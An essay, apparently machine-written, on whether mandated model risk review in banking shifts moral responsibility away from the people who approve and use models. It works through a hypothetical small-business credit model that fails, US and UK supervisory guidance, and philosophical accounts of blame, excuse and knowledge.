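# Does mandated model risk review shift moral responsibility away from human decision makers?

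## What model review is and what it means for responsibility to move

Model review is the formal process an organisation uses to check, approve and monitor the quantitative models that inform its decisions. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, to value securities and to forecast trading losses. Their supervisors have long expected someone other than the builder to test a model before the bank uses it, and regulators are now writing similar review and sign-off duties for artificial intelligence. Review is "mandated" when law or a supervisor calls for it. Mandated review puts several people between a model and the decisions that follow, and the question is whether it also takes moral responsibility away from the people who approve and use the model.

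A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as credit scores, that are used to make decisions. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, traced this risk to errors in the model and to misuse of a sound one. An error suggests that responsibility lies with the people who built and checked the model, and misuse suggests that it lies with the people who applied it, though a single failure can involve both.

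### One credit model, from development to examination

Suppose a hypothetical bank wants a model for small-business loans. The roles in this example follow the 2011 guidance, which describes them in more detail than its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026).

A developer builds the model, a formula that estimates the chance that a business will default within two years. She picks ten years of the bank's loan records and chooses the variables and the statistical method. Nearly all of the records come from years of low interest rates, which she notes in the documentation.

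The head of small-business lending is the model owner, a role to which the Federal Reserve and OCC gave "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". A whole business unit can also hold this role. The owner decides which loans the model will cover and sets the cut-offs. The bank will normally lend if the chance of default is below 4 per cent and will normally refuse if it is above 10 per cent. In between, the loan officer has discretion. The owner must also make sure that the model goes through validation and approval.

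Validation, the technical part of model review, tests whether a model is sound, works as intended and suits its use. The validator, who by definition did not build the model, examines its design and the evidence behind it, compares its estimates with what past borrowers did, and sets out how the bank should monitor it in use. He finds that it does well overall but underestimates defaults on floating-rate loans in the few months when rates rose. He recommends not using it for floating-rate loans above $200,000 until more data come in. Whether his report changes anything depends on what supervisors call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. Even a skilled and independent validator may lack that standing.

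A committee of five senior managers can accept, restrict or reject the model. They are its signatories, so it cannot take effect without their formal approval. The bank earns a good deal from large floating-rate loans. The committee approves the model for every loan and asks for quarterly monitoring in place of the validator's limit. Staff then enter the model in the bank's inventory, which lists, among other things, each model's restrictions on use, its validation dates and the names of the people responsible for developing and validating it.

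The loan officer sees the model's output as a number and a recommendation on a screen. She can override the recommendation if she writes down a reason. That makes her an overseer, someone whose job includes watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs. She knows the model has passed review but has never seen the validator's report. Her particular risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking, either by following its advice or by missing what it misses.

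Once the model is in use, control staff compare predicted with actual defaults each quarter. They also track overrides, because a high rate often means that the model needs repair. Internal auditors check that everyone followed the procedure, without redoing the validation, and the board of directors sets the policy for all of this. Finally, the supervisor's examiner reviews the bank's process. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, wrote in its 2005 article *Model Governance* that "Examiners do not validate bank models". An examiner looks at the scope of the validator's work, the validator's qualifications and what management did about the findings. The examiner then decides whether the process is adequate, so no one at the supervisor has confirmed that the model itself is sound.

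Then interest rates rise. A baker has borrowed $300,000 at a floating rate, with his house as security. The model put his chance of default at 3 per cent, and the loan officer approved the loan. The bakery fails and he loses the house. The bank discovers that 11 per cent of comparable borrowers have defaulted. The developer had documented the gap in her data, the validator had warned about it, the committee had ordered monitoring, the loan officer had used an approved model, and the examiner had found the process in order.

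### Four meanings of responsibility

Someone who asks who is responsible for the baker's loss may have any of four things in mind.

A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it, whatever people feel or courts decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to choose. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, add that a person who deserves blame must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Under these conditions, the committee members seem open to blame, since they had read the warning and could have imposed the limit. The loan officer's case is harder because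 she could have refused the baker but perhaps had no reason to.

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person believes they are. Attributed blame is how much responsibility observers assign to a person or organisation. Researchers can measure the two separately. *Don't blame me* (2026), for example, studied how morally responsible overseers of an automated system considered themselves and, separately, how much responsibility they assigned to the AI and its developer. Felt responsibility and attributed blame can each be mistaken. People often hold the wrong person responsible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible, which depends on how others respond.

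Legal accountability means being liable to sanctions or damages, or having to answer to an authority. The second part of this definition is close to Bovens's in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. In his definition, an accountable actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Legal accountability does not always require personal fault. For example, an employer can owe damages for a wrong that an employee committed.

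In the loan example, any of the four can move while another stays where it was. Suppose the bank adds a green "approved" label to the loan officer's screen, though she already knew that the model had passed review. If the label makes her feel less responsible for each loan, her felt responsibility has moved but her moral responsibility has not. If a local newspaper names her as the person who signed the baker's loan, blame moves to her, though what she knew and could have done at the time has not changed. If a colleague forwards her the validator's report, she learns about the weakness in floating-rate loans and bears more moral responsibility for the next one she approves, even if the bank's legal position and everybody's opinion of her stay the same. If a court orders the bank to compensate the baker, the shareholders pay, but the committee is no less blameworthy.

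Mandated review most directly changes what Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, call role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. They treat having a duty as one of several conditions of moral accountability, so identifying who held the duty does not establish that the person is morally accountable. Their criteria for assigning duties fairly include that the person can carry out the duty with the abilities and support available. A bank policy that makes loan officers "responsible for" catching model errors gives them a task, but it cannot by itself make an officer blameworthy for missing an error she had no means of seeing.

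The word "shift" also suggests that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so the committee must lose whatever the validator takes on. Damages work roughly that way, but moral responsibility need not, because an outcome can have many causes and Porter and colleagues require only that a person's conduct be one of them. Adding a validator may only add another responsible person. To show that review shifts moral responsibility away from a decision maker, one has to show that it reduces the decision maker's own control, knowledge or duty, which is much harder than showing that someone else shares the blame.

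### Three hypotheses about a failed model

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's responsibility, or sense of it, as more people share a task. On this hypothesis, the developer leaves errors for the validator to find, the validator trusts the committee to weigh his caveats, and the loan officer assumes that all of them did their jobs. When the model failed, nobody would have checked it properly, and nobody would answer for it. The idea comes partly from what political theorists call the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) observed that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He still argued for judging each official personally, by what that official caused and willed, and for examining the excuses one at a time.

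*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) formally distinguishes two problems. It defines a person as responsible for a bad outcome if he or she could have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if several people meet this definition, and there is a responsibility gap if nobody does. Suppose all five members of the bank's committee voted for the model. Under this definition, who is responsible for the baker's loss depends on the voting rule. If approval needs all five votes, each member could have stopped the model by refusing, so all five are responsible. If approval needs only a majority, no single member could have stopped it, so none of them is responsible.

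The same reasoning applies to withdrawing a model that has begun to fail. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a prisoner on death row can be saved only if a clemency board and a governor both support it. If the board refuses first, neither party could have guaranteed a reprieve. A bank has the same structure if control staff may only propose a restriction and the committee must then agree to it. When the staff stay silent, nobody had the power to guarantee a better outcome. Giving control staff the authority to restrict a model themselves, as the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended in 2011, closes that gap.

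These results depend on a very narrow definition of responsibility. It leaves out what people knew, though most observers would still blame five managers who voted for a model after reading a warning about it. It also assumes that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov credit that principle to Harry Frankfurt, but Frankfurt is best known for counterexamples to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

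The second hypothesis is the moral crumple zone, a term from Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, for a human who takes the blame for a system over which he or she had little control. Here the bank does find someone to answer for the baker's loss, the loan officer, who signed the loan and did not press her override button. Elish developed the idea from accidents in nuclear power and aviation. An autopilot's certification treats it as working correctly so long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over. If the autopilot meets that standard and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned. Validation could shift blame in the same way, because once a credit model has passed, investigators have less reason to ask about the formula and more reason to ask why the officer went along with it. Elish does not think that every complex automated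 system produces a crumple zone, so this is a possibility to look for in each case.

On the third hypothesis, clarification, review makes responsibility easier to assign. Without review, only the developer might have known about the problem with the low-rate data. The review produced a dated report, a plainly worded warning and a record that a committee read the warning and went ahead, so the committee's members can hardly plead ignorance. *What's my role?* (2024) lists unassigned, duplicated and uncommunicated duties among the ways in which role-responsibility fails, and a competent review process should fix all three. The hypothesis predicts that people will check more carefully beforehand, because they know their names are on file, and that blame afterwards will follow control and knowledge, which in this case means the committee will be blamed. Review could still fail to clarify responsibility.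 The inventory entries that the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested in 2011 include the names of people responsible for development and validation, but do not explicitly include the names of those who approved the model. A warning that never reaches the loan officer also does not clarify her responsibility, except perhaps by giving her an excuse.

Diffusion would spread blame thinly or leave it with no one, whereas the crumple zone would concentrate it on one person, usually a junior one. Both can occur in the same bank. Diffusion could weaken everyone's checking before a failure, and people looking for a culprit afterward could then blame the loan officer. The two can also occur at the same time at different ranks, because the committee escapes blame when only the loan officer is blamed. Porter and colleagues call this evasion the flipside of the scapegoating. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a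 paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes diffused accountability and crumple zones as symptoms of the same pattern of failure.

Clarification and the crumple zone are hard to tell apart because in both, a named individual takes the blame when a model fails. They differ in whether that individual had the control and knowledge to deserve it, so we cannot tell which has occurred by counting who lost their jobs.

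### What a direct test would need

The ideal test would randomly assign mandated review to half of a large group of similar banks. Researchers would plant the same flaws in the same credit models at every bank. They would record how long each person spent checking, which flaws anyone caught, and how responsible each person felt before the outcome was known. After the failures, they would measure whom colleagues, customers and courts blamed. To judge whether that blame was excessive, they would also need an independent finding, for every bank, of who could have known about the flaws and who could have stopped the models. Even with all these data, establishing who was morally responsible would require an argument about what those facts of knowledge and control imply.

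One such experiment would not be quite enough, because review has several parts that could have opposite effects. It adds a second checker, a written record, a signature and a label marking the model as passed. The second checker might make the developer careless, for example, while the signature makes the committee careful. To separate the effects, researchers would need further groups of banks, each with only some of the parts.

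Nobody appears to have run a study like this, which would be difficult because supervisors do not assign their expectations at random and serious model failures are rare. Banks with elaborate review also tend to be larger and to use riskier models, so a plain comparison with other banks would mislead. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a researcher could compare banks just above and just below that figure. But the guidance is not enforceable, and banks on either side of the threshold may run much the same review.

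The available evidence is therefore mostly indirect. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a second checker or an automated recommendation, usually with participants who have little to lose. Official inquiries describe real signatories and real losses, but they follow failures, so they leave out the models that a good validator stopped.

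## What bank rules say about who answers for a model

Bank supervisors have written down who they expect to answer for a model. They can assign only role-responsibility, so their documents do not settle who is morally responsible when a model fails. The older US guidance and the current UK statement clearly show that supervisors did not intend review to relieve the people who approve and use models of their role-responsibility. The newest US guidance contains little about individuals.

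### Owners, control staff and the board in 2011

The 2011 guidance, issued as SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve and as OCC 2011-12 by the OCC, divided the roles in model risk management into ownership, controls and compliance. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

Ownership normally belongs to the business unit that uses the model to pursue its strategy. At the hypothetical bank, the head of small-business lending must make sure that staff develop and use the credit model properly, report any changes to it promptly and give the validator all the information he needs. But the owner's "ultimate accountability" applies only "within the framework set by bank policies and procedures", so its extent depends largely on how one reads those words.

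Control staff measure the risk, manage validation and can restrict a model's use. They could also let a business unit use a model before the usual validation was complete, but only temporarily and under controls such as a deadline. They were to report the problems that validation found to senior management and to business users across the bank, with a plan for fixing them. So control staff failed by not telling the loan officer about the validator's report, which makes it harder to blame her for the baker's loss.

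Model owners and control staff must follow the bank's policy and document their work so that others can check it. Internal auditors test those records and judge whether the validators have the objectivity, competence and standing to do the job.

The agencies said validators should have "explicit authority to challenge developers and users" and to take their findings to more senior people. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank should bar the model or allow it "only under very tight constraints" until the deficiencies were resolved. The committee that approved the credit model for every loan, and settled for quarterly monitoring, would struggle to show that it met this standard if the weakness in floating-rate loans counts as significant. But the agencies did not say who must impose the constraints. They mentioned approval only as a process that the model's owner should see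 completed, and they described no duties for the signatories, who look most open to blame for the baker's loss.

The 2011 guidance says the board of directors is "ultimately responsible" for the bank's approach to model risk, though the agencies expected the board to have senior management run it. The board or its delegates approve the policies and review them every year, and board members make sure total model risk stays within what the bank will tolerate. Ultimate responsibility therefore lies with the board for the framework and with the owner for the model.

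The agencies warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and that users may take good results as proof that the model is safe. Even so, the agencies wrote that decision makers "need to understand the limitations of a model", which counts against the idea that a validator understands those limitations on everyone's behalf.

Their treatment of overrides is more ambiguous. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to ask why users had overridden a model and whether the overrides did better than the model. The agencies looked to overrides mainly for signs of a faulty model, so the override record is mainly evidence about the model. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation does not appear in it. If the bank later compares predictions with defaults, the baker's loan will count as a model error, but the guidance does not call for a similar check on whether the officer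 should have refused the loan.

### What the agencies kept and dropped in 2026

The 2026 guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC, is shorter than the 2011 guidance and much less specific about people. The 2011 guidance set out what banks "should" do, whereas the new text mostly describes what "sound practice involves".

| | 2011, Federal Reserve and OCC | 2026, Federal Reserve and fellow agencies |
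|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, independence and standing |
| Model owner | "Ultimate accountability" for use and performance | No such role |
| Board and senior management | Board ultimately responsible, senior management runs the framework | No section on either |
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | Limits on use are an option, but no one in particular has the power |
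| Use before full validation | Temporary exceptions, or a lack of data | An "urgent business need" can also justify it |
| Overrides | Banks analyse the reasons and the results | No mention |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Internal audit | Assesses the whole framework | Has a role where a bank chooses to include it |
| Inventory | Includes names of people responsible for development and validation | Enough information to understand the risks |

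The agencies kept effective challenge almost intact, along with a general statement that model risk management "benefits from clear roles and responsibilities with well-defined accountability". They added that sound governance identifies the individuals responsible for key activities "from development through validation and ongoing monitoring". That range does not expressly include approving a model or using its output, the two activities that matter most here.

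There is a reasonable case for dropping the detail, since a bank can have a faultless organization chart and still ignore its validators. Reporting lines now appear only as an example of where interests can conflict, and the agencies wrote that good validation depends on rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure". They had similarly warned in 2011 that independence is not an end in itself. But a validator who loses an argument with a profitable business unit can no longer cite the 2011 sentence saying that control staff should be able to restrict the model, because the new guidance contains no equivalent. The OCC did not keep the detail in its handbook either. It withdrew the handbook's model risk booklet, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change.

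Both versions are about harm to the bank. In 2011 the agencies listed financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as the results of model risk, and in 2026 they defined it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Both cover the loss of the baker's house only to the extent that losing customers or reselling houses costs the bank money. An owner who is "accountable" under this guidance is accountable to the bank and, through it, to the supervisor. Other laws protect borrowers, and any duty the committee members have to the baker comes from outside the guidance.

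The new guidance also covers fewer banks and fewer models. Its threshold is $30 billion, compared with the $1 billion the FDIC set when it adopted the older text, though the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that the guidance may apply to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does unusual business. The definition of a model now includes only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.

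The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to determine the controls on these systems through their own governance. The principles still apply to other kinds of AI, so they would cover a machine-learning version of the credit formula but not a generative system that read loan applications. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, and the OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework for more advanced systems.

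### How far the US guidance binds anyone

The agencies wrote in 2026 that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". An examiner can therefore fault a bank for an unsafe practice that the guidance would have prevented, but not simply for departing from the guidance.

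This is a retreat from 2011 in tone, but legally much of it is old. The agencies said in a joint statement in 2018 that guidance creates no binding obligations, and the Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) made that statement a regulation that binds the Federal Reserve itself. Under it, examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they may refer to guidance for examples of sound conduct. One commenter objected that criticism based on guidance would be hard to tell from criticism that merely refers to it, but the Federal Reserve replied that the distinction was clear. For at least its last five years, the 2011 guidance was therefore formally no more enforceable than its replacement.

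Formal enforceability may be a poor measure of what banks felt obliged to do. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, considered whether the 2011 guidance was a "rule" that the Federal Reserve should have sent to Congress before it took effect. GAO's general counsel accepted that the guidance was non-binding but concluded that it was a rule because it had "a substantial impact on the regulated community". The opinion cited the guidance's instruction that "all banks" bring their internal policies into line. This is evidence of what the guidance invited banks to do, but GAO did not examine whether they did it.

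On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed the footnote's reach by adopting a rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November. A practice now counts as unsafe or unsound if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and is likely to do material harm to the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Harm that has already happened can also count. "Matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that examiners issue, must meet a similar test or rest on a violation of banking law, according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026). The OCC (2026) said it wanted examiners to give material financial risks priority over concerns about "policies, process,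 documentation". The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

This probably means that the hypothetical bank would receive no formal criticism for the committee's decision. Eleven per cent of one group of small-business borrowers defaulted, but the bank's finances will be fine unless that group makes up a large part of its lending. An examiner who found the validator's warning before the defaults began would have even less basis for criticism. The bank may still review its models thoroughly, out of habit or self-interest, but calling US model review "mandated" in late 2026 would be an exaggeration except where a regulation requires it.

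### The senior manager in the United Kingdom

In the UK, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects each bank to give a named individual overall responsibility for model risk management. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. Under these principles, the individual should hold a Senior Management Function, one of the top posts for which UK banks must keep a written statement of individual responsibilities. This should be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models, and the statement should record the duty.

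In a policy statement issued the same day under the same title, the PRA reported that banks agreed the chief risk officer was the most likely candidate for the role, but complained that the duties were too prescriptive and seemed to mix the work of the business with the work of those who control it. The PRA answered that the senior manager's responsibility was "additional and complementary" to everyone else's. A bank may appoint more than one such manager, and they may delegate tasks, but they remain accountable for the framework.

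The PRA clearly rejects the idea that making one person responsible leaves others less responsible. Naming the chief risk officer does not reduce the head of lending's responsibility, since owners, developers and users "remain responsible" for developing and using individual models properly. The PRA is also much more explicit than the US agencies were about two groups they neglected, the people who approve models and the people who use them. Whoever approves a model should make sure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations for fixing it. Users, defined as the individuals who rely on a model's output for business decisions, are accountable for taking "known model limitations" into consideration.

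The loan officer is a user under this definition. Whether she failed in her duty depends on what "known" means, because the validator and the committee knew about floating-rate loans and she did not. Elsewhere in the statement, the PRA expects banks to make users aware of limitations in a model's data, so the fairest reading is that she answers for limitations somebody has told her about. A bank that quoted only the sentence about users could make her look culpable, so even a sensible text might lead to a crumple zone.

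The UK wording risks diffusing responsibility in one place, where the PRA says that users, owners and validators "share the responsibility" for monitoring a model's performance. Elsewhere it says that responsibility for monitoring should be clearly defined and that owners, users or developers may do the work. A bank can reconcile the two passages by writing down who does what. If it doesn't, each group has grounds to think that another is monitoring the model.

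SS1/23 sets out expectations, not rules, and the PRA added the word "should" to its main principles to make that clear. It still has more force than the US guidance. Banks must assess themselves against it at least once a year and report the results to their boards, and the senior manager must make sure any shortcomings are fixed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a live expectation "with enforcement bite", though this is the firm's assessment, not a count of penalties. The PRA also applies it to AI, and in October 2025 it met 21 firms to discuss machine learning under the same principles (PRA, 2025).

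### When the supervisor has to approve the model

Capital rules are the clearest case of mandated review. Regulators require banks to hold capital, funding from shareholders and others that can absorb losses, in proportion to their risks. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to calculate some of these risks with its own model, and otherwise must use a standard method. According to the PRA, permission in the UK can cover credit risk, market risk (losses on traded assets) and counterparty risk (the chance that the other side of a contract fails to pay). Revised UK rules start on 1 January 2027, and the new approach for banks' own market-risk models follows a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). US capital rules for banks that use advanced methods also explicitly require validation, as the FDIC noted when it adopted the guidance of the Federal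 Reserve and OCC. Those requirements are regulation, so the limits on enforcing guidance do not apply to them.

When a bank needs permission to use a model to calculate capital, the supervisor in effect signs off on the model, which it does not do when an examiner reviews the bank's process for an ordinary credit model. After a failure, the bank's managers can then say that the regulator approved the model. But the permission covers only the capital calculation, and does not certify that lending based on the same estimates is wise.

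Permission to use an internal capital model also does not mean that a bank has its own accountability in order. SS1/23 applies only to banks with this permission, but the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarifies that meeting its expectations is not a condition of approval, and that a bank receiving its first permission has twelve months to comply. A bank could therefore have an approved capital model for most of a year before a senior manager formally answers for model risk.

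### Whether the wording lets the owner off

None of these texts transfers responsibility to the validator. The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC also keeps a bank responsible when it buys models or validation from outside. A bank that hires outside validators needs someone inside the bank who can understand and evaluate their work and who is responsible for following it up. A bank that buys a model from a vendor must still validate its own use of it. The PRA likewise holds boards and senior management "ultimately responsible" when a model comes from a third party.

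The best evidence for the opposite view is the phrase "within the framework set by bank policies and procedures", which qualifies the owner's accountability. Suppose the bank's directors ask the head of small-business lending about the baker. The head replies that bank policy left restrictions to the committee, that the committee approved the model for every loan, and that the lending unit used it exactly as approved. If the phrase marks the limit of what the owner answers for, this reply is a complete defence.

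The phrase can also mean that the owner has to stay within policy and still answer for the results. This reading fits the document better, because the agencies treated compliance with policy as a separate duty, and accountability for the model's *performance* would add nothing if it only meant compliance. The owner was also supposed to make sure the model was used properly, and someone who has read a warning about large floating-rate loans cannot easily say that making them was proper use. Still, the wording leaves the defence available, and a bank that would rather not blame a profitable manager could accept it.

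The UK text gives the lending unit's head less room to avoid responsibility. Owners and users must comply with the bank's framework and the model's "limitations of use", and the head could argue that the validator's limit was not one of these because the committee declined to make it official. But users must also consider known limitations, whether or not the committee adopted them, and the head knew about this one.

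A bank that follows guidance can still be criticised by its supervisor. During the consultation on the 2021 regulation, a commenter asked the Federal Reserve to treat the practices described in guidance as a safe harbour. The Federal Reserve refused because the examples are general and examiners have to consider each bank's circumstances. That decision concerned only how supervisors treat banks, so a bank can still excuse its own employees for following its policy.

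Some models will also fail even though the framework was sound and everyone followed it. In the 2011 guidance, the agencies accepted that no amount of validation eliminates model risk and that the bank as a whole ultimately bears it. In such cases, nobody may have failed in a duty, and it would then be accurate to blame no one. The baker's case is different because there was a written warning.

Since April 2026, the Federal Reserve and other US agencies have said that "each banking organization ultimately is responsible" for adopting suitable practices, and have left each bank to decide which individuals answer for what. Many banks will presumably keep the model owners and committees they set up under the old guidance. But a bank's policy is now more plainly its own choice, which makes "we followed the procedure" a weaker excuse for the managers who wrote the procedure, though not for loan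 officers, who had no say in it.

These rules describe what people are supposed to do. The 2011 guidance treated formal arrangements as weak evidence of conduct. Banks were to judge validators' independence "by actions and outcomes", and could demonstrate validators' influence through a pattern of cases in which validation had changed a model. The PRA planned to examine a sample of banks during the first year of SS1/23 to see what they were doing in practice. To find out whether owners behave as though they are accountable, a researcher would want the minutes of approval committees, a list of the models that validators stopped, and records of the bonuses paid to owners in the year after a model failed.

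## When relying on an approved model excuses the person who relied on it

Supervisors can assign duties, but whether someone deserves blame for the baker's loss depends on what that person controlled and knew. Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as each necessary, and together sufficient, for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Control here includes freedom to choose, which some accounts list separately.

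The knowledge condition is the harder one to apply to a bank. To deserve blame, a person arguably has to be aware of what she is doing, why it is wrong, what could result, and at least one alternative. Some philosophers require her to foresee the exact kind of harm that occurred, such as a borrower losing his house, while others think she only needs to foresee that someone could be hurt.

### Control and knowledge in the loan example

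The developer controlled the formula but not which loans the bank used it for, and she had documented the gap in her records. Unless she passed over better data, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

The validator knew more about the weakness than anyone. His proposed limit of $200,000 would have prevented the model from being used for the baker's loan, but he had no power to impose it. He could perhaps have taken his findings to someone more senior, which the 2011 guidance said validators should have the authority to do. If he could have and didn't, he is open to some criticism, though much less than the people who rejected his advice.

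The signatories had control, and they had read the warning. Blame does not require knowledge in the strict sense, so they could not excuse themselves just by replying that the warning rested on a few months of data and nobody knew defaults would rise. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man's evidence is too poor for him to know that the arsenic is real, yet he is no less to blame. The committee members believed only that there was a risk, so their case is less clear-cut, but ignoring a serious risk to other people is a familiar ground for blame.

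The loan officer knew she could refuse the baker if she wrote down a reason. But the reason she needed was in a report that nobody had sent her. The power to override a model gives little control to someone who cannot tell when to use it, so her lack of knowledge also reduced her control.

### The case for excusing people who trust a review

Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, find little disagreement among philosophers that ignorance of the facts excuses people who are not to blame for being ignorant. If you fill a friend's car from a petrol can that turns out to contain gin, you have an excuse. So the loan officer also has an excuse, unless her ignorance was her own fault.

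The best argument that it was not her fault is that she could not reasonably have been expected to check the model herself. She would have needed ten years of loan records, training in statistics and probably several months. The bank employs a validator because he has these things and she does not. Her check would very likely have been worse than his, and borrowers would have waited while she did it. Nobody in a large organisation can recheck everything, so a reasonable person in her job trusts a review that she has good grounds to think competent. Someone who takes that much care is not at fault, even if the review turns out to be wrong.

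This argument holds for the loan officer. It does not lower the standard of care, because relying on a better-qualified checker is often the most careful thing a person can do. But it depends on what she knew about the review. If she had known that the committee regularly overruled validators to protect profits, the model's approval would have given her much less reason to trust it.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave a similar account of ordinary machines. He argued that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes how the device will behave. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A model's approval and its list of limitations serve the same purpose as a manual. They make a user answerable for staying within the limits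 only if the user has them, and the loan officer did not.

The committee cannot use this argument. Its members could reasonably trust the validator's statistics, but they cannot claim to have relied on his recommendation, because they rejected it. People sometimes appeal to a review for self-serving reasons. Psychologists call such rationalisations moral disengagement, and Ina Drew's defence after JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss may be an example. But a self-serving excuse can still be a good one if the reliance was reasonable.

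A person with an excuse may still owe an explanation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, separate blame from answerability, which is being open to a demand for one's reasons. An answerable person can reply with a justification, which denies that the conduct was faulty, or with an excuse, which admits the fault but denies that blame is fair. They argue that a person can be answerable without being at fault if her role required her to guard against the harm and she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Their argument is about people who deploy AI agents, but it also applies to the head of small-business lending, who decided which loans the model would cover. It fits the loan officer poorly, since she had no say in the model's limits. So the baker may be entitled to an explanation from the head of lending even if the head did nothing wrong.

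### Where the excuse runs out

A warning can remove the excuse even when it is inconclusive. Suppose three of the loan officer's floating-rate borrowers miss payments in the same month, but she still thinks the model is probably fine. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that people who are unsure whether an action is permissible can be to blame for doing it, because uncertainty about harming others calls for restraint. On his view, she should at least ask someone before approving the next large floating-rate loan.

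The excuse also covers only what the reviewers tested. The credit model estimates the chance of default within two years. If the loan officer uses it for a fifteen-year mortgage, the approval is no evidence that the estimate is reliable for that loan. The committee created a harder problem by approving the model for loans on which the validator had found it unreliable. The loan officer had no way of noticing this, but the signatories did.

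Ignorance does not normally excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John's mistake would normally excuse him, but perhaps not if he had thrown away the instruction booklet without reading it or ignored the warning sign above the button. Holly Smith calls these "benighting acts", actions or omissions that leave a person ignorant of the wrong he later does. The equivalent in a bank might be deleting a validation report unread or telling staff to keep bad news out of the summary.

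Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that senior people can be responsible for a mistake several levels below them even if, as they often say, they could not have known about it. It is enough that they should have known mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because the organisation rewarded people for finishing quickly. The head of small-business lending should expect rushed validators to miss flaws, even without being able to predict which ones.

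Blame can therefore be traced back to an earlier choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, responsibility is derivative when a person does not meet the conditions for it at the time of an action but did meet them at some suitable earlier time. The usual example is a drunk driver who cannot control the car but could have controlled how much he drank. Suppose the head of lending had persuaded the bank, two years before the baker's loan, to cut validation from eight weeks to two and to stop sending reports to loan officers. If validation then misses a flaw, he may not know about it, but he helped cause his own ignorance and theirs.

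Tracing blame back to an earlier decision works only if the person could have foreseen roughly what would follow. Cutting validation to two weeks plainly makes missed flaws more likely. If the reports had stopped reaching loan officers because someone reorganised a mailing list, that person would be much harder to blame for the baker's loss. People who knowingly weaken a review therefore cannot use its approval as an excuse if they could have foreseen roughly what would happen.

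### A signatory who read the warning and one who did not

The bank's treasurer sits on the approval committee. In one version of the case, she opens the validator's report, finds the recommended limit and votes to approve the model for every loan anyway, because she thinks quarterly monitoring will catch any problem in time. In another, she leaves the report unopened for a week and votes the same way after a ten-minute presentation that omits the limit.

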